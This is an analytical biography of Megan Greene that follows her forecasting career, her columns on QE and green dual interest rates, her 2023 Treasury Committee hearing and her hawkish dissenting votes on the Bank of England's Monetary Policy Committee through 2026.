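# Megan Greene: from financial-sector economist to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee

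## Education and work as an economist before 2023

Megan Greene is an American economist who also holds British citizenship. Before joining the Bank of England, she spent more than fifteen years as a private-sector forecaster, held a fellowship at Harvard and wrote a column for the Financial Times. She has sat on the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets UK interest rates, since July 2023, and her second term runs to July 2029.

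The MPC has nine members. Five work at the Bank: the Governor, three Deputy Governors and the Chief Economist. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside for at most two three-year terms. These external members add to the thinking and expertise within the Bank, according to the Bank of England's *Megan Greene reappointed as external member of the Monetary Policy Committee* (2025), and they do not represent any group or region. The government sets the committee's target of 2 per cent annual consumer price inflation, and inflation below the target counts as a miss just as inflation above it does. The committee's main tool is an interest rate called Bank Rate. When it goes up, borrowing costs more and saving pays better, so households and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly, usually after a year or two. The Bank can also stimulate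 the economy by creating money to buy bonds (quantitative easing, or QE), and later tighten policy a little by reducing those holdings (quantitative tightening, or QT).

The Bank's 2 per cent inflation target leaves room for judgement. Greene (2023) gave an example in *Treasury Committee Appointment Questionnaire for Megan Greene*, which she filled in for the MPs who examine new members. If energy costs jumped and stayed high, inflation would rise well above 2 per cent while growth weakened. A committee that wanted inflation back on target at once would raise Bank Rate sharply, which might cause a recession that pushed inflation below 2 per cent and forced it to cut rates again. A committee that looked a few years ahead could raise rates moderately and let weak growth help bring inflation down. Inflation would stay high for longer, but the economy would avoid the recession. Choosing between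 these approaches requires forecasting inflation, and Greene had worked as a forecaster.

### An indirect route into economics

Greene studied political economy at Princeton University from 1997 to 2001 and graduated with honours. Before she became an economist, according to the CV she submitted for her 2023 hearing, she spent a year at the bank JPMorgan Chase, where she prepared presentations for companies selling shares, and then a year in Liechtenstein. There she looked into the country's compliance with international banking standards and advised the Crown Prince on how to combat unethical behaviour in its trusts and foundations. From 2003 to 2005 she taught history and German at Phillips Academy, a school in Massachusetts, where her subjects included Islam and the Mongols.

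In 2005 she went to Nuffield College, Oxford, for an MSc in international relations. She wrote her thesis on the economics of populism in Western Europe and the US and earned a distinction in statistics. (Both of her CVs and the Bank of England list the degree as international relations, but a later employer called it "European Politics".) The CVs list no doctorate. Her first job after Oxford was in political risk at the consultancy Oxford Analytica in 2006 and 2007. She wrote forecasting scenarios for companies and governments and contributed to an index of living standards in more than 100 countries.

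In 2007 Greene moved to the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), The Economist's research business, which sells country analysis and forecasts. As an editor and economist for Western Europe, she covered Greece, Ireland, Italy and Germany, producing political, economic and industry forecasts and credit ratings for each. She also ran Country Forecasts, a product on business conditions in 82 countries, and started a daily blog on the euro area's debts.

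Greece and Ireland shared a currency with Germany, so when investors began to doubt that they could pay their debts, neither country could respond by devaluing. In her questionnaire Greene told MPs that she had become well known for a "very early prediction of the euro crisis", and in particular of Greece's default and Ireland's bailout. Epatko (2010), in *Ireland's Bailout Plan Aims to Ease Broader Economic Crisis*, reported that Ireland had agreed a rescue of 80 to 90 billion euros with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund in November 2010. Greece defaulted in early 2012, when it made its private creditors swap their bonds for new ones, at a loss to them of more than 70 per cent in present value.

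It is harder to establish when Greene made the prediction. She did not date it in the questionnaire. Kroll, which hired her in 2021, dated it to 2006, the year before she started at the EIU. Without a dated text, there is no way to tell whether she foresaw particular events or a general kind of trouble, or how confident she was.

### The Greek forecast of 2012

In 2011 Greene joined Roubini Global Economics, a New York-based firm that sold economic and market research to clients. Its chairman, Nouriel Roubini, was famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis. Working from London, Greene managed eight economists, produced forecasts for all the major Western European economies and helped decide the firm's position on whether the euro would survive. Her CVs give her title as Director of European Economics for all of 2011–2012, but an author's note dated 1 March 2012 still described her as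 a senior economist.

She went to Athens about twice a year and talked to policymakers, bankers, journalists and academics. After a trip in February 2012 she wrote up her impressions, which Fabius Maximus reposted with her permission in *A note from Athens* (2012). She concluded that Greece would eventually default and leave the euro, "but probably not before late 2013".

Greene (2012) went further in March, arguing in *Greece Will Suffer Less If It Leaves Euro Now* that Greece should leave the euro. Greek goods and labour had become too expensive. Inside the euro, Greece could fix this only by pushing down wages and prices directly, which she thought would mean about a decade of depression and would probably be politically impossible. Leaving would bring bank runs, bank failures and controls on moving money abroad, but those looked increasingly likely anyway, so Greece might as well get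 the benefit of a cheaper currency. She answered the objection that Greece had little to export by saying that tourism alone made up about 18 per cent of the economy and was losing customers to Turkey and North Africa. She expected Greece's official lenders to provide bridging loans after an exit, on condition of the same reforms as before.

The last step of the argument is the boldest. Outside the euro, a government that failed to reform would risk losing those loans, and with them, in the worst case, the country's food supply. Greene thought that this threat might finally get the reforms done. She illustrated the need for them with a new bookshop-café in Athens that had no licence to make coffee and could not sell books after six in the evening. (A reader in Greece replied under the Fabius Maximus post that bookshops there sold books until nine.)

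Greece never left the euro. Greene had set no final date, and a forecast that something will happen "eventually" is hard to call wrong, but after more than fourteen years it seems fair to do so. Her forecast of a default is harder to judge. The bond swap was already in the works when she wrote, so she presumably meant a further default accompanying the exit, which did not happen either. She did better on timing than her chairman, Roubini. *Eurozone Is A "Train Wreck"* (Nagraj, 2012) quoted him that same February predicting a Greek exit within twelve months. By December, Greene's colleagues were publishing a report titled "Greece Now Less Likely to Exit in 2013", as an archived list from Roubini Global Economics shows, and in January 2013, according to Greek Reporter, Roubini conceded that an exit that year had become less likely.

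Much of the evidence against an exit was in Greene's own note. She cited a poll in which 70 per cent of Greeks thought that a return to the drachma would make things worse, and she found only one party, the Communists, in favour of leaving. She was about as pessimistic as anyone about the economics of staying, but her forecast also relied on a political judgement that no economic model would have supplied, namely that either the Greeks or their lenders would run out of patience.

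At her Treasury Committee hearing, an MP asked Greene whether she had any experience of interrogating forecasting models (*Appointment of Megan Greene to the Monetary Policy Committee*, 2023). She replied that she had used them at the EIU, built her own at Roubini and run a forecasting team at her later employer, Manulife. She said that standard models handle gradual, proportionate changes well and abrupt ones less well, so a forecaster always has to add judgement.

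### Maverick Intelligence and Manulife

Greene's name last appears in the archived Roubini list on 18 December 2012, on a report about Spain. In 2013 she set up a consultancy in London, Maverick Intelligence, which advised companies and public bodies on how politics and policy would affect economies and markets, mostly in Europe. She also wrote a weekly column for Bloomberg and advised the Irish parliament's inquiry into the country's banking crisis.

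In 2014 the European Central Bank examined the loan books of the euro area's large banks and tested whether they could survive a downturn. Greene wrote in her questionnaire that she "contributed to" that exercise through an advisory board at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. She described the board's job more modestly in her CV, as helping the firm to identify and win business from banks and supervisors, particularly in connection with those tests.

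On 1 October 2014 Manulife Asset Management (2014) announced that it had hired her as managing director and chief economist, with immediate effect. The EIU and Roubini sold research, whereas Manulife invested money, about 281 billion US dollars in mid-2014. Her readers were now the firm's own bond and share managers and the team that decided how to divide money between types of asset. She worked in Boston and led nine economists and strategists. She designed adverse economic scenarios for the risk committee, to test whether the firm's balance sheet would hold up, and briefed the parent company's chief executive every month. She also wrote for clients and supported sales with meetings and media appearances.

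Sources disagree about the dates of these two jobs. Both CVs list Maverick in 2013–2014 and Manulife in 2014–2019. *Megan Greene*, a profile by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, puts the change in 2015, but the move was announced in October 2014. *Chancellor appoints external member of BoE Monetary Policy Committee* (Martinez) gives her only three years at Manulife, but the Watson Institute (2018), a research centre at Brown University, introduced her as the firm's global chief economist at an event in October 2018, four years after she started. Manulife Asset Management wrote in 2014 that she had run Maverick "for the past several years", though it can hardly have been two. The CVs' dates fit the evidence best, but they don't include months, so it is unclear exactly when she opened Maverick and when in 2019 she left Manulife.

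Sources also differ on her job title. Some biographies place her at Manulife and others at John Hancock, because Manulife, a Canadian financial group, trades mainly as John Hancock in the United States. In January 2016 Manulife Asset Management (2016) still called her its chief economist; by the Brown event in 2018 she was global chief economist at John Hancock Asset Management. She lists it all as one post on her CVs. She may have moved within the group, or only the name may have changed.

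### Harvard and Kroll

From 2019 to 2022, Greene held a senior fellowship at Harvard Kennedy School, the university's public policy school, in its Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government. She researched what drives inequality within rich countries and what governments and companies could do about it, and she taught seminars on inequality, sovereign debt crises and central banking. The research was meant to become a book, which her June 2026 CV still listed as forthcoming. Her Financial Times column ran from 2018 until June 2023.

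In September 2021, while still at Harvard, she became global chief economist of the Kroll Institute, the research arm of Kroll. The Bank of England's *Megan Greene* describes Kroll as a business services and risk mitigation firm. She told Kroll's executives how global economic events might affect each line of business, gave clients presentations tailored to their region and industry, and wrote analysis and longer papers for current and prospective clients. She stayed until 3 July 2023, two days before her term at the Bank began.

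In her last weeks there, at a Treasury Committee hearing on 13 June 2023, Greene was asked for her current out-of-consensus call. She said China would probably beat its government's target of 5 per cent growth that year. Disappointing monthly data did not worry her, because the weakness was mostly in investment and she expected consumers to lead this recovery. China's official growth figure for 2023 was 5.2 per cent, so she was narrowly right about the headline number.

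She held academic and advisory posts alongside these jobs and kept several when she joined the MPC, including those at Brown, Chatham House and the San Francisco Federal Reserve. She has been a fellow at Brown's Watson Institute since 2022, teaching graduate seminars on inequality and debt crises. At Chatham House, where she has been a senior fellow since 2020, she was the first to hold a fellowship in international economics named after Dame DeAnne Julius, as Bruegel's *External speakers* notes. Since 2022 she has also served on a committee of outside advisers that gives its view of the economy and markets to the leadership of the San Francisco Federal Reserve, one of the regional banks of the US central banking system.

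## Her published opinions and her appointment in 2023

When the Treasury picked Greene for the MPC in 2023, she had been publishing commentary on central banks for ten years, including advice to them on interest rates, bond purchases and climate change. The MPs who questioned her that June had read some of this work and raised awkward points from it.

### The Financial Times columns

Most of this writing appeared in the Financial Times, where she was a contributing editor and wrote a regular column on the world economy. When the Treasury Committee asked for her most relevant publications, Greene listed 30 articles, 26 of them from the Financial Times, on subjects ranging from Chinese loans to brain health.

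A column Greene wrote for the Financial Times in February 2023, *QE has become 'Hotel California' for central banks*, came up again when she was appointed. In it she compared quantitative easing to the hotel in the Eagles song, which guests can never leave. She took the argument from a paper by Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, and his co-authors. When a central bank buys a bond, the seller deposits the money in a commercial bank. The customer can withdraw that deposit at any time, and the bank holds an equal amount of new reserves (money that banks keep at the central bank). With so much cash available, banks also sell more credit lines, which are promises to lend on demand, because these earn fees.

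Quantitative tightening takes the reserves away, but according to Rajan's data the banks don't cancel the promises. Instead, they replace the lost reserves with assets they can swap for cash at short notice. This works until many banks want cash at once, as happened in the United States in 2019. The central bank then has to buy bonds again to end the shortage, which encourages banks to make still more promises and makes the next attempt at tightening harder. Greene suggested some remedies, such as letting banks meet their cash requirements on average over a period instead of every day, but she thought it might be best not to start QE at all.

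The column depends heavily on one set of American data. Greene acknowledged this at her hearing, calling the evidence "a sample size of one, in a different country". The Bank of England has not so far had the trouble she feared. In *Treasury Committee Re-appointment Questionnaire for Megan Greene*, Greene (2026) wrote that the Bank's bond auctions had had little discernible effect on how well markets functioned. The Bank had also planned from early on to stop tightening while banks still held more reserves than before QE, which is roughly in line with her argument.

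Her October 2022 column was about the British bond market, which had fallen sharply after Liz Truss's government announced tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The headline called the turmoil "a harbinger of global events to come". The Mercatus Center's *Megan Greene on the UK's Recent Market Turmoil*, the page for a podcast about the column, advised central banks everywhere to learn from the turmoil. The headline's prediction looked sound five months later, when Silicon Valley Bank failed in California, partly because rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds.

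In another column, which she discussed on the podcast Macrocast, Greene argued that American policymakers outside the Federal Reserve could do little about inflation. At her hearing, she likewise said repeatedly that inflation was the MPC's responsibility and that the conduct of firms and banks was a matter for other authorities.

### Cheaper loans for green investment

Greene's most controversial proposal contradicted one of her own columns. In December 2019 she had told Financial Times readers that central banks had "no real policy role" in fighting climate change. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, quotes that column next to a podcast interview of September 2021 in which she said her thinking had "totally changed". Her objection had been that central banks forecast only two to four years ahead, whereas the effects of climate change lay much further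 off. The climate-related events of that summer, she said, had disposed of this. (They can't have been the whole reason, because Greene (2021) had already urged the Federal Reserve to do more about climate change in April.)

She also set out the proposal for other central banks in an article for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers. The Jordan Times published it in September 2022 as *Why central banking must go green*. She wrote that central banks should keep their main interest rate unchanged but lend to commercial banks at a specially low rate, even a negative one, if those banks used the money for green investment. Economists call this a dual interest rate.

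Suppose that the main rate is 2 per cent and a developer wants to borrow £100 million to build a wind farm.

1. A commercial bank can normally raise money at about 2 per cent. It adds a margin of 2 percentage points and charges the developer 4 per cent, or £4 million a year.
2. The central bank now offers money for green loans at minus 1 per cent. The commercial bank borrows £100 million on these terms, and the central bank pays it £1 million a year for doing so.
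3. The commercial bank adds the same margin and charges the developer 1 per cent, or £1 million a year.
4. The developer pays its suppliers, whose banks end up with £100 million of newly created reserves. The central bank pays the main rate on these, which costs it another £2 million a year.

The developer saves £3 million a year and the central bank loses the same amount. Rates for savers and other borrowers don't change, since they still follow the main rate. As Greene wrote in her 2021 article, the central bank can help borrowers and savers at the same time. The example assumes that the commercial bank passes on the whole discount, which it might not do without strong competition or an explicit condition.

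The European Central Bank had already tried something similar without the green condition. From spring 2020, banks that kept up their lending could borrow from the ECB at rates as low as minus 1 per cent, while its deposit rate was minus 0.5 per cent. Greene and the fund manager Eric Lonergan described this scheme in *Dual interest rates give central banks limitless fire power*, published by VoxEU in September 2020. They thought the ECB could go much further, to minus 4 per cent for example. They wanted to solve a problem of the 2010s, when interest rates were near zero, inflation was too low and central banks seemed to have run out of ways to stimulate the economy.

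By September 2022, central banks were raising rates to bring inflation down. Greene argued that cheap green loans would help even then, because relying on carbon prices and regulation alone would push up prices, while subsidies for clean energy would reduce dependence on fossil fuels without that effect. Her argument is reasonable for the long run, but in the short run a subsidised loan is still a stimulus, and a central bank that wanted to offset it would have to charge other borrowers more.

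Greene listed several drawbacks. Elected politicians don't want unelected central bankers to decide where money goes, and most central bankers don't want to either, because they could lose their independence. Defining "green" has proved difficult. A government that has used the central bank to fund one cause may ask it to fund others. She concluded in 2022 that dual rates might not be ideal but "may be the only feasible" option, because politicians would already have mobilised private money if they could.

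Her critics thought the first drawback was decisive. The Cato Institute's article argued that subsidies are a job for governments, and that large law firms would game the green definitions. Axios' *How central banks can save the world* (2020) was broadly sympathetic to Greene and Lonergan, but still described the policy as very close to fiscal policy, meaning taxing and spending. Greene and Lonergan answered that monetary policy is whatever changes the quantity or price of central-bank money, which dual rates do. But by this definition a central bank could give £3 million a year to any cause, provided it paid through a loan, and the definition doesn't settle who should choose the cause.

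### The appointment

The Treasury filled the MPC seat by open recruitment. According to the Bank of England's *Megan Greene appointed to the Monetary Policy Committee* (2023), a panel interviewed several candidates and made recommendations to the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt. Two panel members, Clare Lombardelli and James Benford, had been senior economic officials at the Treasury, and the third, Dame Kate Barker, had sat on the MPC for nine years. Hunt announced Greene's appointment on 11 April 2023, praising her "wide experience across financial markets and the real economy".

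She was to replace Silvana Tenreyro, a professor at the London School of Economics who had served the maximum two terms. Milliken's *UK government names Megan Greene to join Bank of England rate committee* reported that Bank Rate had risen from 0.1 to 4.25 per cent in eleven steps since December 2021, and that Tenreyro had voted against further increases since December 2022. Inflation had peaked at 11.1 per cent in October 2022 and was still above 10 per cent. City AM's *Megan Greene to replace Silvana Tenreyro on Bank of England's rate-setting committee* called Tenreyro the "top dove" (a dove is someone who prefers lower interest rates).

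Greene looked more like a hawk. Cutler (2023), in *Brexit critic who attacked Tory 'mismanagement' to set rates*, reports that she told investors in March that the Bank would "end up having to hike more". Cutler also reports that she told Bloomberg in 2017 that Brexit was bad for the UK economically, and told the BBC in October 2022 that there had been "a lot of economic mismanagement" under Truss. Hunt, who was also a Conservative, appointed her despite these criticisms. Elizabeth Martins, an HSBC economist, told reporters that little was known about Greene's views on monetary policy, but that anyone would find it hard to be more dovish than Tenreyro.

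### The hearing of 13 June

The Treasury Committee announced that it would test Greene's personal independence and professional competence. Six MPs asked her 99 questions. The committee could not veto her appointment, but a bad report would have embarrassed both her and Hunt.

Dame Andrea Leadsom, a Conservative, began by asking how Greene could favour special interest rates for green lending, a government policy, and also believe in an independent central bank. Greene stood by the proposal but said she had written it "over a year ago", as a commentator. The fullest version was nine months old. She said the government should set the Bank's aims and the Bank should be free to pursue them. If ministers added green finance to those aims, she said, dual rates would be one way to deliver it, though not the best option.

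This is orthodox constitutional doctrine, but it is not quite what she had written in 2022, when she urged central banks to act on climate change even though most had no formal mandate to do so, and said that acting was crucial to price stability. She could have defended that position, since she noted in her questionnaire that the MPC's remit already mentioned the government's net zero commitment, but she took the safer line.

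China has an arrangement like the one she described. Larsen and Jackson (2025) compared the central banks of China, the United States, the euro area and the UK, and found that only China's used monetary policy meaningfully to support the green transition. Higher government bodies order it to act but leave it a good deal of freedom in how. This was more or less what worried Leadsom, since a central bank can be free to choose its methods and still end up funding whatever the government wants.

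On 24 June 2016, the day after the Brexit referendum, Greene had tweeted that Brexit was "the most damaging blow ever inflicted on the liberal democratic international order". The committee's Conservative chair, Harriet Baldwin, asked whether she still thought so. Greene replied that the term needed defining, that free trade was at the heart of that order and that Brexit had been a headwind for the economy. When Baldwin asked again, Greene neither repeated nor withdrew the claim, but mentioned "a nearby war", the one in Ukraine, and said that there were different shocks.

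Her written case was much better, and it did not depend on the liberal democratic international order. Her questionnaire cited two estimates of business investment after Brexit. Jonathan Haskel, then a member of the MPC, and Josh Martin had compared investment with its longer-term average growth, adjusted for the pandemic, and put the shortfall at about 10 per cent. John Springford of the Centre for European Reform had compared the UK with a combination of countries whose economies had moved like Britain's before Brexit, and found a gap of about 11 per cent. Greene warned against relying on the exact figures and said that the direction mattered most. Less investment means lower potential growth, so the economy can grow less before inflation picks up. In 2026 she added that recent research pointed to a larger drag on trade than economists had expected.

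Baldwin also asked about China. Greene had joined an advisory council at the Hong Kong stock exchange in March 2023, after the Chinese authorities had suppressed protest in the city. She said she had already resigned and would not do such work again while on the MPC, but she declined to comment on Hong Kong's politics. She intended to keep teaching seminars on global inequality, mostly online, at Schwarzman College, part of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Baldwin asked whether the Chinese government ultimately paid for the teaching, and Greene said no, because the college was an American organisation. She said she would be "entirely off-grid" when she went to Beijing to lecture. The commitments she declared in 2026 no longer include the teaching.

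John Baron, another Conservative, asked whether the Bank was right to be raising rates. He argued that rate rises take perhaps a year to work and that the Bank itself expected inflation to fall a long way by December. Greene said that she hadn't seen the Bank's internal data. She said that the delay might be shorter than people thought, and that the Bank was right to worry about second-round effects and to "lean against" whatever was driving inflation. Baron asked the question six times in different forms. The sixth time, she said that the May increase had been "the right decision", given that the Bank had just raised its inflation forecast.

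Her caution is understandable, since markets react to what MPC members say. But a lack of inside information can't fully explain it, because she had none in March either, when she told investors that the Bank would have to raise rates further.

The longest argument was with Dame Angela Eagle, a Labour MP, about whether companies were using inflation as cover for profiteering. Greene, citing surveys of firms, thought they were mostly rebuilding profit margins after a bad year. Eagle replied that firms were unlikely to admit to profiteering in a survey, and that Tesco's margin had doubled since before the lockdowns, to 4 per cent. Greene said food prices had risen by similar amounts in Britain, America and the euro area, so either companies everywhere were profiteering or they were rebuilding margins.

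Neither of them had enough evidence. One would expect a worldwide rise in costs to produce similar food inflation in three places, so the similarity is little evidence about margins, and Tesco is only one company. Telling rebuilding from profiteering would require knowing what margins had been in normal years and how far they had since risen, across whole industries, and Greene did say that the question needed more detailed data. Most importantly for interest rates, she also conceded that firms had been able to raise prices easily and would go on widening their margins if they could, so inflation might come down slowly.

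Eagle then asked why the Bank lectured workers about pay but not companies about profits. Andrew Bailey, the Governor, had called for wage restraint, and Huw Pill, the chief economist, had apologised for his own remarks on pay. Greene answered that competition was a matter for the competition authority and savings rates for a financial regulator, though she wasn't sure which one. Rushanara Ali, also Labour, pressed her to challenge Bailey if he was not even-handed. Greene promised only that she would not lecture anyone herself.

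The Treasury Committee published its report, *The appointment of Megan Greene to the Monetary Policy Committee* (2023), the next morning. Greene took her seat on 5 July, as planned.

By then she had given up her job at Kroll, her place on the Hong Kong council, an advisory role at the Irish parliament's budget office and her regular column. She had told MPs that she might still write for newspapers now and then to explain monetary policy, and the CV she submitted in 2026 lists at least six Financial Times articles since she joined the MPC.

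### The China forecast

Greene had written in her questionnaire that she had long made forecasts that went against the consensus and eventually came true. Baldwin therefore asked for a current one, and she forecast a consumer-led Chinese recovery with growth above 5 per cent. Three weeks earlier she had written more cautiously that China "may exceed" its target. She had been more pessimistic in September 2022, before the government dropped its strict Covid controls, when she wrote a column about China's "disastrous 'three Ds'".

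The growth forecast was close to the Chinese government's own target. The forecast that consumers would lead the recovery mattered more for other countries. Earlier Chinese recoveries had relied on investment, which drew in machinery and other goods from abroad. Greene told MPs that if households led this one by spending on services at home, it would add less to other countries' growth and inflation.

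Three years later the committee asked her how the forecast had turned out. She answered that China had met its target of about 5 per cent, but that growth "has not been consumption-led as I predicted", and that she no longer expected it to be. Trade had supported growth instead. In 2025 China exported about $1.2 trillion more in goods than it imported, and its current account surplus, a broader measure that includes services and investment income, exceeded 3 per cent of GDP. These figures are from two years after the year she was forecasting, so they are better evidence about the longer trend than about 2023. Still, she was wrong about the distinctive part of her forecast, that the recovery would stay mostly within China. By 2026 she was warning that the trade imbalances between China, Europe and the United States could end in a financial crisis.

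In a second forecast in the 2023 questionnaire, which got less attention, Greene expected the United States to enter a recession in late 2023 or early 2024. This was a common view at the time, but no recession occurred.

In 2026 the committee also asked for her next out-of-consensus forecast. She chose stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers hold real assets, nearly always in dollars, to keep each token's value fixed. She wrote that in five years people would wonder why they had spent so much time talking about them. Her forecast that Greece would eventually leave the euro had no such date. She expects tokenised deposits, ordinary bank deposits in a similar digital form, to overtake stablecoins, but expects both to survive.

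## Her votes and arguments on interest rates since 2023

At her first MPC meeting, in August 2023, Greene voted with the majority to raise Bank Rate from 5 to 5.25 per cent. Consumer prices and private-sector pay were both rising by around 8 per cent a year when she joined. By 5 November 2026 she had taken part in 27 rate decisions and had disagreed with the majority in eight, or very probably nine, of them. Each time she wanted Bank Rate a quarter of a percentage point higher than the majority did.

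| Meeting | Majority | Greene |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Hold at 5.25% | Raise to 5.5% |
| November 2023 | Hold at 5.25% | Raise to 5.5% |
| December 2023 | Hold at 5.25% | Raise to 5.5% |
| August 2024 | Cut to 5% | Hold at 5.25% |
| August 2025 | Cut to 4% | Hold at 4.25% |
| December 2025 | Cut to 3.75% | Hold at 4% |
| June 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | Raise to 4% |
| July 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | Raise to 4% |
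| September 2026 | Hold at 3.75% | Raise to 4% (very probably) |

Greene (2025) explained the first four of these votes in *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee*. In autumn 2023 pay was growing by more than 7 per cent a year, and services inflation, at around 7 per cent, was higher than the Bank's models could explain. She was also worried about financial markets. The Bank's August forecast had assumed a couple more rate rises because investors expected them, and she thought a hold would make borrowing cheaper just when the Bank wanted it to be more expensive. By December investors were betting on cuts, and mortgage rates had fallen by half a percentage point since the November meeting.

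She stopped voting for a rise in February 2024, when the falls in pay growth and inflation had gone on long enough to look like trends. They had happened with Bank Rate held at 5.25 per cent, without the extra quarter point she had voted for. In August 2024 she opposed the first cut. Pay, services prices and output had all grown faster than expected, and she suspected that the economy had changed in a lasting way, perhaps through lower potential growth, and would need high rates for longer. She became less worried about this in the autumn and voted for cuts in November 2024 and in February and May 2025.

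In her next two dissents, Greene opposed cuts that passed 5–4 in August and December 2025. By August the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4 per cent, and its staff had found that people's inflation expectations react more strongly to actual inflation once it reaches 3 to 4 per cent. Greene (2026), in *Annual Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, gave this as a reason for opposing the August cut. By December she thought that the risk of persistent inflation had diminished, but rates no longer seemed to be restraining the economy much, and she feared that the Bank would cut too far, have to reverse course and lose credibility.

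The Bank reversed the December cut less than eleven months later because of a war that had not started when the committee voted, so the reversal is weak evidence that Greene was right in December. She was on the winning side of two equally close votes to hold rates, 5–4 in November 2025, as Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision* reported, and 5–4 again in February 2026. If she had switched sides at either meeting, the Bank would have cut.

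One member voted for a rise in April 2026, according to RegAlert (2026), a service that tracks regulators' publications. It was not Greene, because she reported seven dissents in 24 meetings up to June to the Treasury Committee, and other meetings account for all seven. In June she and Pill voted for a rise, according to the minutes in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). Catherine Mann, another external member, joined them in July, according to the next set of minutes, also titled *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). The September vote was again 6–3. Xinhua's *Bank of England maintains benchmark interest rate at 3.75 pct* (2026) did not name the three who wanted a rise, but they were almost certainly the same three, since energy prices had stayed high and Greene was still arguing for tighter policy in October.

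She has also voted for quantitative tightening, although as a columnist she had thought it would be hard to carry through. She supported reducing the Bank's bond holdings by £100 billion in the year from September 2023, by another £100 billion the following year, and by £70 billion in the year from September 2025. In 2026 Greene cited staff estimates that the programme had raised long-term interest rates by 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points, which she considered modest.

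### Why supply shocks worry her

When a war cuts off oil and gas, households first pay more for petrol and heating. Firms then pay more for fuel, transport and materials, and pass some of the cost on. If energy prices settle at a higher level, these effects drop out of the annual inflation rate after a year or so. But inflation can last much longer if workers demand higher pay to make up for lost purchasing power, and firms raise prices again to cover the pay or restore their profit margins. Greene was already concerned about these second-round effects at her 2023 hearing.

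Central banks usually tolerate the initial rise in prices, since higher interest rates can't produce more oil and take effect too slowly to stop it. They try to prevent the second-round effects, but raising rates unnecessarily would weaken the economy further.

Greene mainly argues that the UK can no longer treat such shocks as rare. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the war in the Middle East hit it within six years, and she expects more shocks from tariffs, sanctions and climate change. People who have recently lived through high inflation notice sooner when prices start rising, and they respond when they negotiate wages and set prices. An increase in oil prices may therefore cause higher and longer-lasting inflation than it would have after a decade of stability. In February 2025 Greene warned that a fifth year of above-target inflation might have made second-round effects easier to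 trigger. A year later she added that inflation expectations fall less readily than they rise.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 tested this argument. About a fifth of the world's seaborne oil and a quarter of its liquefied natural gas normally pass through the strait. Oil rose from about $66 a barrel before the war to an average of $100 between the Bank's April forecast and its June meeting. In an Ipsos survey for the Bank, the inflation that households expected over the following year rose from 3.2 per cent in February to 4 per cent in May, and their expectations for two and five years ahead rose slightly.

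Evidence from firms was less clear. Greene told MPs that in the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank's survey of companies, firms' expected price increases for the year ahead had jumped from 3.4 per cent before the war to 4 per cent in May. Those figures are correct, but according to the June minutes, the May figure was down from 4.4 per cent in April. The pay rises that firms expected to give had not changed.

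### The case for a precautionary rise

In its April 2026 forecast, the Bank set out three scenarios. Scenario A followed the energy prices markets then expected and had no second-round effects. Scenario B had higher and longer-lasting energy prices and some second-round effects, and Scenario C had more of both. In a speech in June, Greene added her own Scenario M, with larger second-round effects than B but less extreme energy prices than C.

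Bank staff then calculated what would happen if the MPC set rates for one of these scenarios, found out the following year that it was in another, and adjusted rates in response. Greene compares holding Bank Rate with raising it, both if second-round effects turn out small, as in Scenario B, and if they turn out large, as in Scenario M.

| | Small second-round effects (B) | Large second-round effects (M) |
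| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold now | The right decision | The MPC raises rates late; inflation peaks higher and stays above target for the whole forecast period |
| Raise now | The MPC lowers rates again; output is slightly weaker, and inflation is back at target by the end of the forecast period | The right decision |

Greene calls a rate rise insurance because raising rates unnecessarily would do less harm than wrongly holding them. An unnecessary rise would reduce output a little, while a mistaken hold would lead to years of above-target inflation, which in her view would make people still more sensitive to the next shock. She also thought that raising rates promptly would steady expectations and make large second-round effects less likely.

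The logic is easy to write down. Call the damage from wrongly holding H, the damage from wrongly raising R, and the probability of large second-round effects p. Raising is the better bet when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means when p is greater than R / (R + H). If wrongly holding were four times as costly, the MPC should raise rates even if it thought large second-round effects only 25 per cent likely, because the threshold would be 20 per cent. (The numbers are only an illustration. Greene did not publish a ratio or a probability.)

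She had used similar reasoning in February, before the war, to argue for slower cuts. The Bank could speed up later if it cut too slowly, but if it cut too fast it might have to raise rates again, and after nearly five years of inflation above target, people might not believe that it would bring inflation back down.

The comparison is persuasive, but it leaves out Scenario A, which has no second-round effects. Dave Ramsden, a Deputy Governor, thought in June that A was about as likely as B. A rate rise would presumably do more harm under A than under B, and the case for insurance would be weaker.

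### Why most of her colleagues disagreed

Six members voted to hold in both June and July. One of them was Clare Lombardelli, by then a Deputy Governor, who had sat on the panel that interviewed candidates for Greene's seat in 2023.

Alan Taylor, an external member, accepted in June that unequal risks could support a case for a rise, but said this was "far from my assessment given my own scenario probabilities and trade-offs". In the formula, his p was too low to justify a rise. Sarah Breeden, another Deputy Governor, also considered large second-round effects unlikely, because demand was weak and workers had little bargaining power. Andrew Bailey pointed out that the MPC's remit allows it to return inflation to target slowly if moving faster would cause unnecessary swings in output.

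They also thought the economy already had its insurance. Investors had expected rate cuts before the war, and when they stopped expecting cuts, two-year fixed mortgage rates rose by about 0.8 percentage points without any action by the Bank. Greene and Pill replied that this could reverse if the Bank didn't follow through with a rise. Greene had made the same argument in September 2023. It's a good one, but it means market expectations can always be a reason for tightening, because the Bank should deliver a rise when investors expect one and push back when they expect cuts.

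Part of the disagreement was about how tight policy already was. Taylor put Bank Rate at 0.75 percentage points above neutral, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, whereas Greene doubted that it was much above neutral. The neutral rate cannot be observed directly. Taylor also noted that inflation would have been at target in April without the energy shock. In *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*, Taylor (2026) described underlying inflation as falling and slack as building up in the months before the war. This is strong evidence for his side, but less strong than it looks, because Budget measures were expected to lower inflation temporarily in April. Greene had warned in February that they would take off about half a percentage point and that this effect would unwind by the following spring.

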